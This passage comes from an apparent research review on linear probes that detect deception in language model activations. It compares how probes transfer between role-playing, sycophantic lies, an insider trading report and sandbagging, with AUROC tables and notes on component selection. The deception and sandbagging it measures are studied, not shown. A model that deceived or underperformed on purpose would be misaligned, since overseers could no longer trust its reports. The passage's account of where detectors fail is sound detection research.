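They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and excluded three kinds from training: sentence completion, short-answer questions and summarisation. A probe trained on the remaining tasks was about 70% accurate on the excluded ones, 14 points better than the single-dataset probe. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high performance.

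These figures are accuracies with a fixed cut-off at zero, so the TruthfulQA probe may have ranked some of the new answers correctly but put them on the wrong side of the cut-off. Without AUROCs, we can't tell how much of the 14-point gain came from a better direction and how much from shifting the scores relative to the cut-off.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, and it performed about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. This is adaptation, because the training data included examples from every test domain. The result still shows that one direction can detect both sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods, even though probes trained on either alone fail on the other.

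They also found five perpendicular directions that worked across domains by repeatedly fitting a probe to all the domains and removing its direction from the activations. After they removed these shared directions, new probes could still classify their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the others. A probe can therefore score well on a dataset by using any of several directions, some general and some useful only on that dataset. Training on varied data makes a probe more likely to use the general ones, but Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss a new kind of deception.

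### Keeping the components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (ICML 2026 workshop) tried to improve transfer by removing directions instead of adding data. They applied PCA to activations from the role-playing data and kept the 100 components with the most variance. They then searched for a small set of these components that would let a probe trained only on role-playing detect other kinds of deception.

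In one version, a search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new task. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. The role-playing data still determined the probe's weights, but the new task's labels determined which components it could use, so this method adapts the probe to the new task.

The other version used no data from the new task. For each component, a language model read the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated how well it should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest observed rating twice. The AUROCs on the two harder tests were:

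| | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components from descriptions recovered 78% of the available gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Taking the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both, so reducing the number of dimensions doesn't explain the improvement. The experiment used one model and one training dataset, and a third test was too easy to show a difference between the methods.

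A component's weight in a probe was a poor guide to whether it would transfer. The components most important to the role-playing probe transferred no better than the full activations. The components most important to a sandbagging probe scored below chance on sandbagging when their weights were fitted on the role-playing data. Some of these components probably indicate deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, much as the polarity-dependent axis reverses between affirmative and negated statements.

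A contrastive projection has the same problem. It can suppress some directions and amplify others, but if all its labels come from role-playing, the loss favours directions that separate the role-playing examples. A direct test would be to train the projection on the 19 components chosen from descriptions and compare it with a linear probe on the same components.
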